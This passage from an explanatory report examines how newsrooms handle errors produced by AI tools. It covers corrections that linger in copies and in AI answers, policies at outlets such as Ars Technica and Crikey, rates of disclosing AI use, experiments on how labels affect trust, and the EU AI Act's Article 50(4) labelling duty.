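Correcting an article on one site does not change the copies on other sites. One of the Iranian operation's articles, a column on the cost of American power in the Iran war, ran in the *Port St Joe Star*, a Florida weekly. The *Star* took it down, but Tobitt reported in October 2026 that what appeared to be the same column was still on the site of another Florida newspaper, the *Apalachicola Times*.

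The *Star* had received the column by email from PeaceVoice, a small think tank that regularly sends articles to newspapers. A distributor like this knows where it sent an article, so it can warn the other newspapers more easily than any one newspaper could. Without a warning, the same faulty article can remain in several newspapers. Porlezza and colleagues cite a 1999 German study which found that about 90% of news agency reports were correct, but that newspapers multiplied the errors in the rest instead of correcting them.

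Archives can preserve a provisional fact as if it were final. The Associated Press story by Hanson gives the *Enterprise*'s count of seven affected stories, but the editor was still checking others at the time. KSL's archived copy of that story, *Wyoming reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake quotes and stories*, carries a general warning that its information may be out of date but doesn't identify which facts have changed. A link to a later count would be more useful.

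An error can also survive in AI answers after an article is corrected. A model may have been trained on the first version, or its search tool may have stored an old copy of the page. A search may also return the corrected article along with several uncorrected copies. Deleting the original can make this worse, because then only the copies can be found. Keeping the page at the same address with a prominent note is safer, as the Mississippi Free Press did when it removed the column by Wales.

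There is little evidence on whether AI answers reflect corrections. After Vandermeersch's false quotations came to light, one of the people he had misquoted searched for the words he had attributed to her, as she describes in CJR. Google's AI Overviews wrongly pointed her to somebody else's speech, which quoted her on a different subject. One search can't show how often AI systems repeat a quotation after a newsroom has withdrawn it. Full Fact's daily tests found chatbots presenting outdated figures as current, so chatbots could plausibly also keep repeating a figure after a newsroom has corrected it.

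A newsroom can test whether AI assistants still repeat its serious errors after a correction. On the day of the correction, a week later and a month later, the editor could ask several assistants what the pool repairs will cost, and save each answer with its citations. If one still gives £2.4 million and cites a property website that copied the original article, she can ask that website to correct its copy.

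## Disclosure rules, newsroom policies and law

Readers learned from the correction to the pool article that an AI tool had removed Ann Marsh's name. Newsroom policies and laws affect whether the editor could use that tool and whether the newsroom had to tell readers. Some rules cover what staff may do with a model, such as shortening an article. Others cover disclosure, which means telling readers that the newsroom used a model and for what. A third group determines whether the writer, the editor or the publisher is responsible for an error. A newsroom can have one kind of rule without the others. For example, a rule requiring a "made with AI" label does not determine who pays if Marsh sues.

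### What newsroom policies require

Many policies mainly describe good intentions. In Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), journalists "strive to verify" AI-generated material, and chatbots may answer readers without prior human review if they have safeguards and editors monitor them. The Austin Chronicle, a Texas newspaper, calls its policy "something closer to a statement of purpose" because a detailed one would quickly go out of date. Such statements can guide a conscientious reporter, but after an error nobody can establish whether the reporter strove to verify the material.

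In 2023 the Associated Press told staff not to use generative AI to create publishable text and to treat its output as unvetted source material. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* also treats output as unvetted, requires "active human editorial oversight and approval", and asks contributors to tell their editors about any use of generative AI. In Reisjå and Løvlie's Norwegian study, the public broadcaster NRK and the newspaper VG both required a person's approval, and VG also had a rule on informing readers.

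An editor can test each policy by asking what evidence would remain if everyone followed it.

| Policy | Main rule | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2023 | Output is unvetted source material | None specific to a model's text |
| NRK | A person approves AI-generated content | An approval, but no sign of what the person checked |
| VG | A person approves the content, and readers get clear information about AI use | An approval and a general notice |
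| Quanta Magazine | Editors oversee and approve, and contributors disclose use | The contributor's message to the editor |
| Ars Technica | No AI-generated material, except labelled demonstrations | None, because obeying a ban leaves no trace |

Quanta's request is useful because it gives the editor something to follow up before publication. None of the five rules in the table specifies a check on a model's text that leaves a record. A newsroom could add one in two sentences: "The reporter notes the document page or recording time beside each quotation and figure. A second person checks each one against the source and initials it."

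For the pool article, one line of the record might read "£1.4 million, survey, page 6", followed by the news editor's initials. Checking 12 such lines at a minute each would take 12 minutes. Somebody could initial a line without opening the survey, but a colleague could later recheck a sample of the lines, which would be impossible if the record said only "active oversight".

### Broken rules at Ars Technica and Crikey

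Ars Technica already had a written policy on AI-generated material when it published the false Shambaugh quotations. In a note reproduced by 404 Media, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote that the site publishes such material only if it is clearly labelled and included for demonstration. He added, "That rule is not optional, and it was not followed here."

Benj Edwards, who had used the tools, said that he and his co-author had written the article themselves and that the staff had always respected the ban on AI-generated articles. He may have seen no conflict with the ban because he wanted the tools to extract quotations, not write the text. The rule, as Fisher stated it, limits what can be published but doesn't require reporters to compare quotations with their source, a check that would have exposed the error.

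The co-author, Kyle Orland, said he follows the rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". This qualification is reasonable because a co-author can't see which tools a colleague has used. Ars Technica later published a version of its internal policy for readers, which the AI Incident Database lists among the responses to the case. Publishing the policy helps readers hold the site to its rules, but somebody would still have to open the source to catch an error like Edwards's.

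Crikey, the Australian site that removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, had a stricter rule. It announced in June 2024 that it intended to ban AI-generated news, which it called "unhuman slop", according to UTS (2024). In March 2026 Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of one of the articles. Tarnawsky told Crikey that she had used ChatGPT only for help such as proofreading and "better phrasings", not to write the article.

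The editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, admitted that Crikey had not sent Tarnawsky its guidelines before she submitted the article. Tobitt quotes Black as saying that the site needed to be clearer with new contributors and to catch such problems before publication. Contributors can't be expected to follow a rule they have never seen, particularly one that prohibits an AI spell-check. Schwartz Media, which publishes the *Saturday Paper*, does not allow AI in its journalism either, but it responded to a similar breach in the opposite way to Crikey, keeping Tarnawsky's article online with a note.

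Similar confusion can arise when writers use AI to organize their research notes. The *Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* removed an opinion article by an academic who said she had used Microsoft's Copilot to structure her own notes, according to an AI Incident Database entry dated 31 May 2026. The newspapers said the article did not meet their standards on AI use. Editors could avoid some of these disputes by listing permitted and prohibited AI tasks in the commissioning email and asking writers to reply with what AI tools they used.

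Staff can also follow a review rule and still miss an error. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, requires reporters to review AI-generated versions of their articles. Columbia Journalism Review describes one such version in the *Sacramento Bee* that mixed up different women's experiences in a story about sexual assault allegations against a politician. The reporters had reviewed it and missed the mistake. The newspaper later removed the incorrect sentence without publishing a correction, which apparently broke another McClatchy policy.

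### How rarely American newspapers disclose AI use

For their audit of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles that the AI detector Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper. Seven of the articles, or 3.5%, disclosed AI use to readers. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 2% and 7%.

The researchers also looked for a public AI policy on each of the 200 newspapers' websites and found none at 186. Twelve newspapers allowed AI under stated conditions, and two, the *New York Post* and the student newspaper *Michigan Daily*, prohibited it. If the detector flagged an article at a newspaper with a ban, somebody may have broken the rule, or the detector may have been wrong. Newspapers without a public policy may have had an internal one, as Ars Technica did.

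A model may only have polished some of the 193 articles without a disclosure, so they should not all be counted as deception. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers publish three lists: uses that need no disclosure, such as grammar checks; uses that do, such as summaries and heavier rewriting; and uses they prohibit. They also recommend that reporters log their AI use and that outside contributors state theirs when they submit an article.

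Some undisclosed uses are harder to defend. The audit found AI-generated replies in *Dear Annie*, an advice column that many newspapers carry. Even if the advice contains no factual errors, a reader who writes in about a family problem presumably expects a person to have thought about it.

When disclosure is this rare, an article without a label tells readers almost nothing. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 articles, of which 91 contain AI-written text, the audit's overall share. If newspapers label 3.5% of those, about three have a label. The other 88 are among 997 unlabelled articles:

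share of unlabelled articles with AI-written text = 88 / 997 = 8.8%

If newspapers labelled no articles, 9.1% would contain AI-written text without a label, so readers currently learn very little from the absence of a label. If newspapers labelled 90% of the articles that contained AI-written text, only about 1% of unlabelled articles would contain any. The calculation assumes that the 200 audited articles are typical, but the conclusion would be much the same if the true disclosure rate were twice as high.

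### Why Norwegian newsrooms loosened their labels

In January 2025, all four newsrooms that Reisjå and Løvlie studied required clear labels on content made with the help of AI. Labelling generally became less clear and consistent over the next ten months. VG dropped its rule that AI-generated content must be clearly labelled and instead made a broader promise to explain how AI contributes to its journalism. Dagbladet dropped its article labels around the spring. By the September election, both newspapers linked to general information about AI in the newsroom at the bottom of every article. The broadcasters NRK and TV2 had public guidelines, but readers had to search for them.

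The managers' main reason for not labelling all AI use was practical. Dagbladet's AI manager said that AI was now involved in too many parts of the writing process to label, and that readers probably expected it in most cases. VG's manager said that the newspaper does not tell readers when it uses Excel. A Dagbladet journalist made a similar comparison with Google and the telephone.

The comparison with a spreadsheet holds when a model finds a page number that the journalist then looks up. It is weaker when a model chooses words, because a spreadsheet would not have put the slanted phrase "working capital" into TV2's election quiz. None of the four quizzes had an AI label. A general link looks the same under an article that a model drafted as under one written without AI, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

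TV2's intern thought she could have been more open about using AI. She argued that people lose confidence when they can no longer judge for themselves what is AI, and that clearer labels might strengthen trust in the long run. NRK's manager, by contrast, had noticed at the start of the year that readers became more sceptical when they learned that AI was involved, and he doubted that AI was worth using if it made them trust the broadcaster less.

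### How labels affect trust

Experiments support his observation. Russell and colleagues cite a study by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, in which Americans rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. The label made people more likely to reject both false and true headlines. Labels may therefore make readers more cautious without helping them find errors.

In an experiment, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed Americans real AI-generated news articles. Readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, although they did not judge them less accurate or less fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about journalism. Listing the sources used to generate the article largely removed the effect. This suggests that a newsroom should disclose both its use of AI and the sources of its facts.

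Labels also don't reliably protect readers from persuasion. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, messages about public policy changed people's views about as much with an AI label as without one. The messages were arguments rather than news reports, but the result matters for opinion pages. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the audit's detector flagged a larger share of opinion articles than of other articles.

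The best argument for labels is that readers want to know when AI was used. The audit cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 76% of Americans said it was important to be able to tell whether AI had made a text, and 56% said they would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI wrote it. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey, only 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30% with news made by people and AI together. A newspaper that hides its use of AI will lose these readers' trust if they find out.

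The same figures show why a newspaper might not disclose its use of AI. If one local newspaper labels its AI-written articles and its rival does not, readers may move to the rival, even if the rival checks its articles less. A rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage. Some caution among readers is justified, since the audit found hallucinations far more often in AI-generated articles than in human-written ones. But a general label gives the same warning for a carefully checked summary as for one that nobody read before publication.

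A more specific note could help with this. Under the pool article, it might read: "An AI tool shortened this article. Our reporter compared the short version with the council's survey and her interview with Ann Marsh." Readers would learn what the model did, who checked its output and which sources they checked it against. None of these experiments tested such a note, although the result for lists of sources is encouraging.

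### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

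The rule therefore "does not require a label on everything AI touches", as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) puts it. Most newspapers already have a publisher with legal responsibility, so whether they must label will usually depend on the review.

Under European Commission guidelines (2026), text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and cultural developments open to public debate. One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the pool story, is an AI-generated summary on a newspaper's website of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The newspaper must label the summary unless the exemption applies.

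The guidelines require people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as its accuracy or the trustworthiness of its sources. A written policy or a quick approval is not enough.

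| What the newsroom does with an AI summary of the pool article | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| A reporter who knows the subject checks its facts, and the publisher takes responsibility | No |
| An editor corrects the spelling and clicks "approve" | Yes |
| A second model checks it, and no person does | Yes |
| An editor approves it, then a model rewrites it before publication | Yes |
| A chatbot writes it for one reader, and nobody else can see it | No, because the newspaper has not published it |

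The fourth case could affect even a newsroom with a careful editor. Under the guidelines, any substantive change by AI after the review ends the exemption. A newsroom whose app turns approved articles into new alerts would therefore have to label the alerts or have somebody review them. A chatbot on the newspaper's site falls outside this duty when only the person who asked can see its answer. However, a separate part of Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

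Newsrooms may often fall short of the Commission's standard, because Manninen found little checking in Finland and Lewis and colleagues found little in Britain. If an editor has a model rewrite a press release and checks only the style, the result needs a label. At Quartz's pace of 52 stories a day, one person could hardly check the facts in every story. It is also unclear whether TV2's intern had the "relevant knowledge" to review a quiz question about the wealth tax.

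The European Commission's guidelines list standard editing, such as spelling and grammar correction, among the exceptions to disclosure. Some of what Tarnawsky did with ChatGPT would probably count as standard editing, although "better phrasings" might go beyond that. So Crikey's policy prohibited some uses that European law doesn't require a publisher to disclose.

Proving that a review took place is harder. Under the guidelines, publishers can cite professional standards as evidence. They can also follow a voluntary code of practice. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised the code as a way to show compliance. Under the code, media companies that already follow editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name who is responsible and describe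 how they organise reviews, but they don't have to document the review of each text.

This spares small publishers a lot of paperwork. But a newspaper could have a sound procedure and a named publisher without any record of whether anyone opened the pool survey. Yu and colleagues add that approving a finished text is poor evidence of editorial control, because a model may already have determined which sources the journalist saw.

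The exemption could also change what a label means. If European publishers label only what they must, readers will see labels mainly on text that nobody properly reviewed, and they will have good reason to distrust it. Publishers that also label carefully reviewed articles would make labels a less reliable sign of poor review, unless they mention the review.

The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and provides the translations. National authorities can use the guidelines to interpret Article 50, but the duty itself comes from the Act and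 has applied since August.

### Who answers for errors

To use the exemption, a person or company must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. In its guidelines, the Commission also asks publishers to make that person's or company's identity and contact details easy to find. Marsh would then know where to complain. The publisher can still discipline the editor, but it can't tell Marsh that the chatbot was responsible.

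According to European Commission guidance, an organisation can be responsible for an AI system that a freelancer operates on its behalf and under its control. This clearly covers a freelancer who uses the newspaper's own summary tool. It applies less clearly to a contributor who uses ChatGPT at home without telling anyone, although the newspaper is still responsible for what it prints.

In newsrooms, blame often falls on the reporter. Tomás Dodds, who led the study of Dutch newsrooms, discussed one such case in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* He thought it fair to expect a journalist to know the basics, but said the employer had "no clear guidelines, no clear structures and no training". The case prompted the editor of Isthmus, a news organisation in Madison, Wisconsin, to write an AI policy with help from Dodds's lab, which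 also ran sessions for her staff.

Newsroom staff can enforce rules on AI through a union contract. Politico's contract with its journalists' union required the company to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect their jobs, and to ensure human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. The union brought a case over AI-written live summaries of political events in 2024 and a tool that generated policy reports for subscribers. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. Staff usually have no such remedy when the promise of human oversight appears only in a public policy. The contract protects employees, so a reader misled by a summary could not have brought the same case.

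The FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in early 2026, proposed to put similar duties into state law. News organisations would have to label content created substantially with generative AI and have a person with editorial control review it before publication. They would also have to tell their staff how they use AI. Under Article 50(4), a European newspaper can avoid the label by reviewing the text, but the New York bill would require both the review and the label. The AI-written summary of the pool article would need a label even if the reporter had checked every figure against the survey.
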